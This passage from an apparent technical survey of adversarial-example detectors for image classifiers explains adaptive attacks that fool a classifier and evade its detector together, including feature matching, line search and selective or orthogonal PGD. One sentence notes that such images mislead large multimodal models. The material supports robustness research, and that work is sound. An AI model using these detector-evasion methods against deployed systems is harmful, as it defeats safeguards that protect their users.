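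Unlike the Carlini-Wagner loss, the first term has no cut-off, so the attack can keep increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong class even when this makes the input easier to detect.

The formula is also unclear about which label Φ uses. Logit detection tests the image with the label the classifier gives it, but the formula uses y, which stands for the true label in the first term. An attack coded that way would try to keep an image of a 4 plausible as a 4 while also trying to stop the classifier from calling it a 4. Accuracy would then rise with λ because of how the formula is written. This can't fully explain the trade-off, which also appears with marginal detection, where no label is involved.

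### What happened as the detector weight rose

The main results are for logit detection on MNIST with a budget of 0.2. "Classifier only" is the PGD attack that ignores both the detector and the random codes. The other attacks account for the codes.

| Model | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Detection rate | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ | Classifier only | 57.4% | 66.3% | 14.4% |
| GBZ | λ = 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6.0% |
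| GBZ | λ = 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 16.7% |
| GBZ | λ = 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| GBZ | λ = 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8.4% |
| GBY | Classifier only | 35.9% | 79.3% | 13.3% |
| GBY | λ = 0 | 22.0% | 91.9% | 6.3% |
| GBY | λ = 0.1 | 52.0% | 66.9% | 15.9% |
| GBY | λ = 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| GBY | λ = 10 | 93.3% | 17.2% | 5.5% |

As before, the detection rates are shares of the successful attacks. The 66.3% in the first row could not be a share of all images, because that attack fooled GBZ on only 42.6% of them.

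For both models, each increase in λ lowered detection and raised accuracy, and no setting made both low. The rows with no detector term show the same trade-off. Taking the random codes into account made the attack on GBZ much better at fooling the classifier, but its joint success fell from 14.4% to 6.0% because the detector caught many more of the images. A variant of PGD with momentum lowered GBZ's accuracy to 27.4% at the same budget, but logit detection caught 93.1% of its successes, leaving a joint success rate of 5.0%.

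In this experiment, the detector also stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GBZ, and slightly more against GBY, while rejecting about 5% of clean images. Without a detector, the attack would have succeeded on 64.5% of images against GBZ and 78.0% against GBY. With logit detection, it succeeded on 22.3% at its best setting.

But 22.3% is more than a fifth of all images. Li and colleagues are right that this attack could not make both the classifier's accuracy and the detection rate low, but an attacker needs only one image that gets past both models. The setting that gets the most images past both has neither the lowest accuracy nor the lowest detection rate.

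The attack's best success rate could also be higher than the table shows. The tested values of λ are a factor of ten apart, so a value in between might do better. An attacker with both models can also run all four settings on an image and use whichever result works. For GBZ this would succeed on at least 22.3% of images, and on as many as 53.4%, the sum of the four rates, if no two settings worked on the same image.

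GBZ and GBY have exactly the same accuracy and detection rate at λ = 1. That is unlikely for two different models and may be a copying error. If so, one of the two peaks is wrong, but both models already have joint success rates of about 16% at λ = 0.1.

### The other two detectors

The appendix also reports attacks on marginal and KL detection, though only at λ = 0.1. The last two columns show joint success against each detector when the attack ignores that detector and when the attack includes it.

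| Model | Detector | Accuracy, detector included | Detection rate, detector included | Joint success, detector ignored | Joint success, detector included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ | Marginal | 47.9% | 36.5% | 11.5% | 33.1% |
| GBZ | Logit | 44.6% | 69.9% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| GBZ | KL | 45.0% | 91.5% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| GBY | Marginal | 43.8% | 47.0% | 7.2% | 29.8% |
| GBY | Logit | 52.0% | 66.9% | 6.3% | 15.9% |
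| GBY | KL | 32.8% | 93.3% | 6.2% | 4.5% |

Marginal detection was the weakest, and the attack beat it together with the classifier on about three in ten images.

KL detection is the best evidence for the defence, because it still caught more than 90% of successful attacks, including those aimed at the other two detectors. Using all three detectors would have held each of these attacks to a joint success rate of about 5% or less. Together, the detectors could also reject as many as 15% of clean images, if each rejected a different 5%.

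However, none of the attacks targeted more than one detector, and the one on KL detection looks poorly tuned. Targeting the detector as well as the classifier raised GBZ's accuracy from 35.5% to 45.0% without lowering the detection rate, so the attacker would have done better to target the classifier alone.

It is also unclear whether the shared generative model causes this protection. Li and colleagues ran the KL attack on DBX, a discriminative classifier that does not model how probable images are. Its accuracy rose from 17.0% to 35.9%, and KL detection stayed at about 93%. These results are similar to those for GBZ and GBY, even though the argument about improbable images does not apply to DBX.

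### A much weaker result on photographs

Handwritten digits are easier to model than photographs. Two of the fully generative designs labelled fewer than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so Li and colleagues used only the airplane and frog classes for their main tests on photographs. On this two-class task, which they call CIFAR-binary, GBZ and GBY labelled about 90% of clean images correctly.

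With a budget of 0.1, the combined attack on logit detection left accuracy at about 60% for GBZ and 30% for GBY. The detection rates are given as around 6% and 1% in the paper's text, and as 7.8% and 1.8% in the full results. These rates are close to or below the share of clean images the detector flags, so the detector caught attacks no better than flagging images at random would.

| Model | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Logit detection rate | Joint success |
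|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ | Detector ignored | 57.0% | 45.1% | 23.6% |
| GBZ | Detector included | 58.5% | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GBY | Detector ignored | 28.5% | 22.6% | 55.3% |
| GBY | Detector included | 29.2% | 1.8% | 69.5% |

There is almost no trade-off here. Evading the logit detector lowered the attack's success rate against GBY by only about one percentage point, from the 71.5% it would have reached without a detector. KL detection did better and caught a little under half of these attacks.

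Li and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 10,000 and got almost the same results each time. They suggest that the attack found the same "hole" in the model at every setting, a region near the real images where the model gives a high probability to images that do not belong there. The penalty's cut-off may also help explain the similar results, because the penalty is zero once an image is below the threshold, and increasing λ then has no effect.

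They attribute the weakness to the model comparing images pixel by pixel, which is a poor guide to whether two photographs look alike. A supporter of the shared-model argument can therefore argue that the CIFAR-binary experiment tested an inaccurate model, and that a better one would restore the protection seen on MNIST.

Li and colleagues ran deep Bayes on features from VGG16, a standard image network, with all ten CIFAR-10 classes. At a budget of 0.05, PGD reduced the accuracy of VGG16 alone to zero. The GBZ version kept an accuracy of 24.2%, and logit detection caught 96.8% of the successful attacks. But these attacks targeted only the classifier. Li and colleagues did not report a combined attack on this version, and they warned that an attacker with full access might find images whose features are close to those of the wrong class.

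### Two tests that pull in opposite directions

A defence can also try to create the conflict deliberately. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) starts from two properties of natural images. Random noise rarely changes the label a classifier gives them, but a few well-chosen gradient steps can change it to almost any other class. Misclassified regions are therefore close to a natural image, but only in rare directions.

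Their detector checks for both properties. The noise test adds random noise to the image and measures how much the class probabilities change. The step test runs a PGD attack on the image and counts the steps it takes to reach a randomly chosen class. A second version counts the steps to reach any other class. The detector flags the image if any of the three numbers is too high.

An ordinary adversarial example lies just inside the wrong class, so noise easily pushes it back and the noise test detects it. To pass that test, the attacker has to move the image further into the wrong class, but then it is too far from the other classes and the step test detects it. When Yu and colleagues attacked the noise test alone on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the noise-test scores began to overlap with those of natural images after about 100 attack steps. At almost exactly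 that point, the step counts began to separate from those of natural images.

For an attacker who knows the whole detector, they used a loss with four parts:

λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

L₁ is low if the classifier gives the image the wrong label, and L₂ is low if the class probabilities stay the same under noise. L₃ is low if one gradient step would move the image into another randomly chosen class, and L₄ is low if one step would move it out of its current class. L₃ and L₄ stand in for the step counts, which are whole numbers and have no useful gradient.

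Here λ multiplies the classifier's term, so a higher value favours fooling the classifier, the reverse of its meaning elsewhere. Yu and colleagues set it high enough for the attack to fool the classifier almost every time. Having to attack both models therefore raises the detection rate rather than the classifier's accuracy, and the joint success rate is roughly 100% minus the detection rate.

The table gives detection rates for the PGD version of this attack on ImageNet, at a false positive rate of 20% in each column. The L∞ budget is 0.1, which is about three times the common 8/255 and often large enough to distort the image visibly.

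| Attack's learning rate | Noise test alone | Step test alone (chosen class) | All tests combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack took larger steps, it passed the noise test more often and the step test less often. The combined detector caught at least 49% of attacks at every setting, including those using a Carlini-Wagner loss. An older detector called feature squeezing, which compares predictions before and after simplifying the image, caught almost none at the same false positive rate.

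At the worst-case detection rate of 49%, about half the attacks still succeeded, while the system rejected one clean image in five. At a false positive rate of 10%, the worst detection rate was 26.4%. On CIFAR-10, the worst rate was 37.4% at 20% false positives and 18.7% at 10%. Yu and colleagues explain that their CIFAR-10 classifier tolerated much less noise and that smaller images tend to be further from other classes, so neither assumption held well. They recommend the detector only where both assumptions hold. The detector is also slow, taking about five seconds on a clean ImageNet image.

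The two tests can't literally be mutually exclusive, as they describe them, since most natural images pass both. Their results support the narrower claim that this attack could not find an image within its budget that passed both tests and had the wrong label. Other researchers later had much more success against both this detector and deep Bayes with better attacks.

### Success rates that peak in the middle

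In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) also base a detector on the conflict between keeping a change small and getting a wrong label. They model how a network's hidden-layer features are distributed for each class. If an attacker slightly alters an image of a frog to get the label "airplane", the image's features should be unusual for an airplane and too typical of a frog. The detector measures how much the class probabilities from these feature models differ from the network's.

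They attacked both models on CIFAR-10 by minimising the size of the change to the image plus a weighted sum of a classifier loss and a detector loss. At a false positive rate of 14%, larger changes fooled the classifier more often but were also easier to detect overall. With an average L2 change of 2.5, fewer than 40% of attempts fooled the classifier, and more than 40% of those that did went undetected. The share of attempts that fooled both models peaked at about 25%, at an L2 change of about 2.9.

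Miller and colleagues compare this with the 19% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks that their detector missed at a false positive rate of 12%. They conclude that full knowledge of the detector helped the attacker only modestly.

The 25% is a low estimate of what an attacker could do, because the search was crude. It went through the image changing one colour value of one pixel at a time by a fixed step of 0.05, and kept the change if the loss fell. It did not use gradients, and it could miss improvements that require changing several pixels together.

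The drop in joint success after the peak is not protection either, because an attacker who may change the image by more than 2.9 can still change it by only 2.9. With a perfect search, joint success could only rise or stay level as the budget grew. The same applies to the deep Bayes results at different budgets, where an attacker who knew about the detector would not have used the full 0.5.

The largest drop in attack success comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*. They noticed that attacks making very small changes to an image result in low classifier confidence, while attacks that produce high confidence leave more traces in the pixels. This trade-off is close to the one between ambiguous and improbable images in deep Bayes. Their detector uses one network to detect traces in the image and another to process a gradient that reflects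 the classifier's confidence.

The detector's image and gradient networks caught different attacks. Removing the image network lowered accuracy at detecting Carlini-Wagner attacks on ImageNet from 96% to 68%. Removing the gradient network lowered accuracy on DDN, an attack that makes smaller changes, from 91% to 76%.

Chen and colleagues then added a detector loss to the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its success rate dropped from 77.8% to 7.0% on ImageNet, and from 77.5% to 8.9% on Caltech-256, another set of photographs. These numbers look much better for the defender than those for deep Bayes, but they may be due as much to the attack's loss as to the detector. The loss adds the size of the change, the classifier loss and the detector loss, with no weights to tune. On ImageNet, the average L2 change rose by only about 10%, from 0.143 to 0.159. The attack failed 93% of the time there, and because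 it had no fixed budget, it could have made much larger changes.

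## The case that a better attack removes the protection

Li and colleagues attacked deep Bayes with full knowledge of the defence and found a trade-off between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. A year later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the same model with the same knowledge and managed to do both almost every time. On this view, Li and colleagues found a trade-off only because their attack was poor.

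Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), including the detector by Yu and colleagues, and reported every result. Nearly all of the original papers included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence, whereas hardly any papers did in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still weakened all thirteen defences using only well-known techniques.

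They concluded that researchers had the right tools but used them badly. Many had taken an attack that beat an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to the new one. The replacement attacks were consistently simpler than the originals, because each extra term in a loss is another way for the search to go wrong.

### Copying the features of a natural image

A detector relies on some difference between attacked images and natural ones. An attacker can remove that difference by choosing a natural image that already has the wrong label, and altering their own image until the network responds to both in the same way. This is called feature matching. If x is the image to alter and x_t is a natural image of another class, the attacker uses PGD to minimise

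‖h(x′) − h(x_t)‖₂², with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here h is the output of one of the network's layers, such as the logits. The altered image still looks like x to a person, but everything the network computes after that layer is nearly the same as for x_t.

Suppose a natural photograph of an airplane has logits of 2 for frog, 7 for airplane and 1 for truck. An ordinary attack on a photograph of a frog might produce −5, 30 and −3, which gives the label "airplane" but is far from a real airplane's logits. With feature matching, the attacker aims for 2, 7 and 1, so that the label is "airplane" and any detection score computed from the logits is normal.

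The loss needs no detector weight, because matching the features of a single natural image both fools the classifier and evades the detector. The attacker can try many natural images and skip any that the detector flags. The attack works only if the budget allows a close match and the detector depends only on the matched features. A detector that uses the pixels directly might still pick up the changes.

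Tramèr and colleagues used feature matching against a test proposed in *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019). The test adds random noise to an image and measures the average drop in the predicted class's lead over each other class. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with under 1% false positives, and that even an attacker who knew about it could not evade it.

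The score is the lead without noise minus the average lead with noise. These made-up numbers show why the usual attacks fail if the threshold is 3:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 30 | 25 | 5 |

PGD makes the classifier far more confident than it is about natural images. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the class boundary, where noise easily pushes the image back across. Averaging PGD over noise makes the wrong label more stable but leaves the classifier's confidence abnormally high.

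An attack that matches the logits of a natural image also matches its confidence. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the attacked images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten kinds, compared with the 71.4% that the original paper claimed for this type of network. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching loss over noise, the detector caught none. They do not give the false positive rate but note that it is above 0%, so the detector flagged natural images more often than attacked ones.

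Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently developed a very similar attack, which matches the average logits of the target class with and without noise. They compared it with two other attacks on CIFAR-10. All three used PGD with a budget of 8/255 and fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The table gives detection rates at 5% false positives for one noise level. The second detector is a small neural network they trained on the same logits.

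| Loss used in the attack | Original test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.9% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit matching | 2.2% | 1.6% |

This is unusually clear evidence that the choice of loss matters, because the network, the budget and the optimisation method stay the same. The attack in the second row is already adaptive, and Roth and colleagues had suggested that an informed attacker would need it. Anyone who stopped testing after that attack would have concluded that the trained detector was strong.

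A related method still works on much larger systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used PGD on public image encoders to create images that models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 misread.

### A second attack on deep Bayes

Tramèr and colleagues saw a warning sign in the published results for deep Bayes. PGD had not reduced accuracy to zero on MNIST, even with a budget of 0.5. That budget is large enough to turn every digit into the same grey square, which a classifier could label correctly only about one time in ten. PGD had left the GBZ model with 11.6% accuracy, so the attack did slightly worse than erasing the digit would have.

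They also suspected the model was too complicated for a standard attack. GBZ scores each class by combining four parts: how closely the image it rebuilds from a latent code matches the original, how well the label it predicts from that code matches the class, and two terms for how probable the code is.

More PGD steps and more random codes did not help the attack, but trying thousands of random changes to each image reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50%. The cause was the model's own randomness. When run repeatedly on the same clean digit, the model returned a wrong label 5–10% of the time. At 5%, an attacker who submits an unaltered image 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one wrong label. Drawing more codes would fix this but make the model slower.

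To find a more reliable attack, they compared the four parts of the score and found that only the label part varied much between classes. They then applied PGD to that part alone and averaged over 100 codes instead of 10. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, accuracy fell below 5%, while the PGD attack by Li and colleagues had left it at 32.5%. Accuracy also fell below 5% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

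This finding weakens the argument that a wrong label should make an image look improbable. That argument assumes the model chooses a label by comparing how well each class explains the image. In GBZ, the parts of the score that measure this were about the same for every class, so they hardly affected the label.

Tramèr and colleagues focused on KL detection because it had performed best in the original tests. The new attack was not yet designed to evade the detector, but KL detection still caught only 20% of the attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. Roughly 75% of attempts on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

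They first tried to evade KL detection by minimising its score directly, which was slow and did not work. They then succeeded with feature matching on CIFAR-10, where deep Bayes works on VGG16 features. They altered each image until its features resembled those of a clean image from another class. This attack, which Li and colleagues had warned about, fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

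On MNIST, each altered digit got past both models about 90% of the time, depending on which codes the model drew. To check whether this randomness caused the remaining failures, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed, which did not change the model's accuracy. The attack then succeeded on every image. Its loss had no detector term. PGD made the true label less likely, and the attack stopped at the first step where the image also passed the detector.

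These tests used the code and models that Li and colleagues had released, but Tramèr and colleagues do not state the false positive rate.

The MNIST result does not overturn all of the original case. A budget of 0.3 visibly damages the digits, and the combined attack by Li and colleagues used 0.2. The new attack also did not target marginal or logit detection, the two tests for improbable images. At a budget of 0.3, logit detection had caught 91.5% of the PGD attacks that were not designed to evade it, so it might catch some images that pass KL detection. This is less of a concern on CIFAR-10, where logit detection uses only the VGG16 features. An image that matches a natural image's features closely enough should pass it too.

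### When a lower loss means a worse attack

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. An attack that uses an inconsistent loss can fail even if the optimiser finds the best possible value. This is a different problem from the flat gradients described earlier, where the loss may be consistent but hard to optimise.

They do not make this criticism of deep Bayes, but it applies to the loss that Li and colleagues used in their combined attack. The attack minimises the log-probability of the true label plus λ times the amount over the detection threshold. The table compares two possible images, with λ = 1 and only one random code:

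| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the true label | about −1 (probability 0.37) | −12 |
| Amount over the detection threshold | 0 | 5 |
| Loss | −1 | −12 + 5 = −7 |
| Classifier | Wrong label, with probability 0.60 | Wrong label |
| Detector | Does not flag it | Flags it |

A is a full success and B is a failure, but B has the lower loss, so an attack that had already found A would move on to B if it could. Making the true label even less likely would lower the loss by 11 points, even though it no longer changes the predicted label, and the detector's part of the loss would rise by only 5 points.

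A larger λ can reverse this. With one code, A has the lower loss if λ is above 2.2. Li and colleagues summed over ten codes, which makes the first term about ten times larger if the codes give similar values, so λ would have to be above 22. The highest value they tried on MNIST was 10.

But no value of λ makes the loss consistent. A third example is an image, C, that the detector does not flag. The classifier gives C's true label a probability of 0.30 and each of the other nine classes about 0.078, so it still labels C correctly and the attack has failed. Yet C's loss is about −1.2, slightly lower than A's. The detector penalty is zero for both images, so changing λ cannot change which loss is lower.

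A cut-off on the classifier term solves the problem:

max( 0, log p(true label) − log p(most likely other label) ) + λ · max( 0, Φ − δ )

As before, Φ is the detection score and δ its threshold. Apart from exact ties, this loss is zero only if the classifier is wrong and the detector does not flag the image. A now scores 0, B scores 5λ and C scores about 1.35, so A has the lowest loss for any positive λ. The loss might still rank two failed images in the wrong order, but it can no longer rank a failed image above a successful one. The losses that Carlini and Wagner used in 2017 already had a similar cut-off.

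The inconsistent loss makes the original trade-off difficult to interpret. The published rates describe only the attack's final images, and it may have produced successful ones earlier. Stopping at the first success, as the later MNIST attack did, avoids this problem. However, the flawed loss does not prove that an image like A existed within the budget. Only an attack that finds such an image can prove that.

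### Between two tests that seem to conflict

Yu and colleagues had tried to pass their own noise and step tests by minimising a sum of four terms, with an adjustable weight only on the classifier's term. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient descent could lower all four at once. They also noticed that switching between two common classifier losses changed the results far more than usual. In one case, the switch raised the attack's success rate from 8.5% to over 32%.

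Tramèr and colleagues traced this to the released code. Standard PGD under an L∞ budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so its steps are always the same size. The code used the gradient itself, which can be 0.00001 or smaller when the classifier is confident and as large as 1 when it is unsure. The detector's step test had the same problem, so the number of steps, which was supposed to indicate the distance to the boundary, also depended heavily on the classifier's confidence. Yu and colleagues told them that leaving out the sign was deliberate, but Tramèr and colleagues thought that including it would probably have made the detector stronger.

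Their own attack did not use a combined loss. They first ran 100 steps of standard PGD to get an image x′ that the classifier confidently mislabelled. They then looked for a suitable point on the straight line between the original image x and x′:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

At α = 0 this is the original image, and at α = 1 it is the confident adversarial example. The line between them crosses into the wrong class. The image fails the noise test just past that boundary and the step test much further in, so the attack looks for a point between the two that passes both tests.

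A binary search finds such a point quickly. Suppose the search starts at α = 0.5, where the image passes the noise test but is too far from the boundary. It then tries 0.25. If that image is too close to the boundary and fails the noise test, the next value is 0.375, and so on. If an image fails both tests, the attack creates a new x′ and starts again. (The printed instructions swap the two updates, which would move the search in the wrong direction.)

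Under the original L∞ budget of 0.1, this attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet. The detector caught no attacks on either dataset. Yu and colleagues had reported worst-case detection rates of 37.4% and 49% on these datasets at a 20% false positive rate. Tramèr and colleagues do not say which false positive rate they used, but a detection rate of zero is unacceptable at any useful threshold.

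So the two tests did conflict, in that moving an image away from failing one brought it closer to failing the other. But some images could pass both, and the original attack had failed to find them.

Some of these successes may be fragile. Tramèr and colleagues mention that the search sometimes needed an α below 0.0001, but they do not say how often. With a budget of 0.1, such an α would change each pixel value by less than 0.00001. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so saving the altered image would erase the change.

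### How far the results reach

A successful attack on a defence is stronger evidence than a failed one, because it produces images that get past both models. But it is evidence only about the version tested. Tramèr and colleagues say they are not claiming that the techniques are worthless, and that some versions may make models more robust. They think researchers who claim this should support it by testing the defence against a strong adaptive attack. One defence in their study, which trains its detectors on adversarial examples, kept part of its robustness.

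Feature matching may also work less well on other classifiers. Earlier research found that if a network is trained to resist adversarial examples, it is hard to make one image imitate the logits of another class. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expected that their logit-matching attack would probably fail if Roth and colleagues' test used such a network. They left open whether a different attack would succeed.

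The attackers studied each defence closely and tried several ideas before one worked. A defender could object that this gave them the benefit of hindsight, but an attacker with perfect knowledge can do the same. Because attacks need to be tailored to each defence, Tramèr and colleagues advise against treating theirs as a standard test. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

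They contacted the researchers behind all thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve groups confirmed that the results were accurate, and the other did not respond. Some of the original claims had been cautious. Li and colleagues had said they did not expect generative classifiers to resist every attack, and Yu and colleagues had described their detector as a significant hurdle that attackers might still overcome.

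Hosseini and colleagues tried to repair the noise test by training a new detector on images from their own logit-matching attack. It caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false positive rate, but when they attacked the classifier and the new detector together, the detection rate dropped to 1.7%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) re-tested the defence against an attacker who does not know how the test works but can submit images and adapt to the responses.

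Tramèr and colleagues suggested follow-up tests for the other two defences. One was to check whether their attacks also work on other generative classifiers. Another was to add the missing sign to the step test used by Yu and colleagues and see whether this makes the detector harder to evade.

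## Whether the two goals conflict or the optimiser fails

When an attack can lower the detection rate only by fooling the classifier less often, it may be because no image within the budget both fools the classifier and evades the detector. In that case, the two models protect each other. Or such images may exist, but a loss that adds the two goals together leads the attack away from them. The published numbers can look the same in both cases, and a failed attack is not enough to distinguish them unless the example is simple enough to check every possible change.

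### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an input has only two numbers. The change δ is an arrow on a flat surface, and the budget limits its length to 1. Let w be the direction that pushes the classifier towards an error and v the direction that raises the detection score, both with length 1. The dot product w·δ measures how far δ goes in the direction of w. The classifier gets the label wrong if w·δ is at least 0.6, and the detector misses the attack if v·δ is at most 0.2.

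The angle θ between w and v determines how much the two goals conflict. At 90 degrees, moving along w has no effect on the detector. At 0 degrees, any change that helps fool the classifier raises the detection score by the same amount.

The attacker's best option is to go exactly 0.6 along w and use the rest of the budget to move away from v. An arrow of length 1 that goes 0.6 along w has 0.8 left at right angles to it, so the lowest detection score that still fools the classifier is

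0.6 · cos θ − 0.8 · sin θ

At 15 degrees the score is 0.37, which is above 0.2, so no attack can succeed. The score drops to 0.2 at about 25.3 degrees. At 30 degrees it is 0.12, so solutions exist.

But an attacker who uses a weighted sum may not find them. Maximising w·δ − λ v·δ means going as far as possible in the direction w − λv. At 30 degrees, this gives:

| λ | w·δ (at least 0.6 needed) | v·δ (at most 0.2 allowed) | Result |
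|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | Wrong label, flagged |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.59 | Wrong label, flagged |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.13 | Full success |
| 1 | 0.26 | −0.26 | Right label, not flagged |

The attack works only if λ is between about 0.76 and 0.81. An attacker who tried 0.1, 1 and 10, as Li and colleagues did on MNIST, would fail every time and see the same trade-off as at 15 degrees, where no successful attack exists. The attack on USAD by Zhou and colleagues in effect uses a fixed weight of 1, which would also fail here.

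A finer search over λ solves the problem here, because both conditions are linear and the budget is a disc, which guarantees that some λ works whenever a solution exists. Neural networks offer no such guarantee. Suppose an attack can reach only three images:

| Image | Progress towards a wrong label | Detection score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | Wrong label, flagged |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | Full success |
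| C | 0.5 | 0.0 | Right label, not flagged |

With the same weighted sum, B beats A only if λ is above 1 and beats C only if λ is below 0.5, so no value of λ makes B the best choice. A loss with cut-offs, as described in the previous section, ranks B first, but the attack can still stall before reaching B if the two gradients cancel out.

### A badly chosen weight in practice

*TriScore* (2026) gives a clear example of a weight that makes a weak detector look strong. TriScore is an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data. The paper's tests include a joint attack on the classifier and detector at several values of λ. The table shows the joint success rate for two of the four networks tested, at a 5% false positive rate.

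| λ | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0% | 16.3% |
| 0.25 | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 26.2% | 31.0% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 21.6% |

With λ = 0.5, the attack succeeded on nearly every input within the budget. Someone who tested only λ = 2 could have reported that the system stops about 70% of attacks by an adversary with full knowledge. On Swin-T, an attack that ignored the detector succeeded only 16% of the time, which would have seemed to support that claim. Based on its sweep of λ, *TriScore* rightly does not claim robustness to this attack.

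### Alternating steps against the honeypot defence

The attacker can also avoid adding the goals together. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, tried a weighted sum and then a different method on the same defence, so we can see how much the method matters.

Shawn Shan and colleagues proposed the defence in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019). During training, the defender plants a "trapdoor" in the classifier, a pattern that reliably produces a wrong label when someone adds it to an image. An attacker who follows the gradient towards a wrong label tends to find an image that affects the network in much the same way as the trapdoor. The defender records φ, the average hidden-layer output for images that contain the pattern. The detector then flags an image if its own hidden-layer output, h(x), points in nearly the same direction:

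h(x)·φ / ( ‖h(x)‖ · ‖φ‖ ) > τ

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two outputs point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Results for the honeypot defence use the AUC (area under the curve), which summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher detection score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The defence had a reported AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks and still had 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attacks, which could change the image 6.3 times as much.

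Carlini first maximised the usual weighted sum, the classifier loss minus λ times the similarity. He used an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. He tuned λ by hand, found 5 too small and 10 too large, and settled on 8, which lowered the AUC to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

He then dropped λ and let the current image decide which goal to work on:

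- If the classifier already gets the image wrong, take a step that lowers the similarity.
- If the classifier still gets it right, take a step that raises the classifier's loss.

The two kinds of step often pointed in opposite directions, so each undid part of the one before. To prevent this, Carlini removed from each classifier step the part that would affect the detector. With g_x as the gradient of the classifier's loss and g_d as the gradient of the similarity, the step becomes

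g_x − ( g_x·g_d / ‖g_d‖² ) · g_d

which is at right angles to g_d. (Carlini's printed formula divides by ‖g_d‖·‖g_x‖ instead, which gives a right angle only if the two gradients have the same length.)

The AUC fell from 0.46 with the weighted sum to 0.02, so the detector almost always rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught no attacked images. The defence, the budget and the attacker's knowledge had not changed, so optimising the weighted sum had missed much better images. However, the weighted sum had already brought the AUC below 0.5, and Carlini did not report how often either attack fooled the classifier.

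He also found that the attacker does not need to know φ. Ordinary attacks tend to resemble the trapdoor, so the attacker can generate some, average their hidden-layer outputs and use the result as an estimate of φ. He broke the defence two and a half hours after first looking at the code.

Shan and colleagues then added more randomness and layers to their trapdoor defence. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* acknowledges that attacks tailored to trapdoors weaken them, and calls its evidence for possible remedies preliminary. Carlini left open whether a stronger attack would beat the new version.

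### Selective and orthogonal PGD

Carlini then developed the idea into a general attack with Bryniarski and three other researchers at UC Berkeley. They call the problem with a weighted sum "perturbation waste", meaning that the attack uses some of its budget to exceed one goal while the other is still unmet. This happens in the last row of the 30-degree example, where the detection score is −0.26, although 0.2 would be low enough, and the classifier still returns the right label.

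They also point out that one λ has to work for the whole search, much as c does in the Carlini-Wagner attack. In the worst case, no fixed value works and the attacker would have to adjust λ during the attack.

Bryniarski and colleagues propose two attacks that avoid this. Let L be the classifier's loss for the target label t, and g the detection score. Both attacks take steps that lower L or g, depending on which goal they are working on, and stay within the budget as in ordinary PGD.

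| | Classifier does not yet return t | Classifier returns t |
|---|---|---|
| Selective PGD | Follow ∇L | Follow ∇g |
| Orthogonal PGD | Follow ∇L without its component along ∇g | Follow ∇g without its component along ∇L |

(The table follows their description of orthogonal PGD. The printed formula subtracts the wrong component and would not produce right angles.)

Selective PGD solves the 30-degree example. With steps of length 0.1, it reaches w·δ = 0.6 after six steps, when v·δ is 0.52. The next step moves directly away from v, which lowers w·δ to 0.51, so the attack steps along w again. It keeps switching between the two directions, and after 34 steps it reaches w·δ = 0.60 and v·δ = 0.15, so it fools the classifier and evades the detector without using λ.

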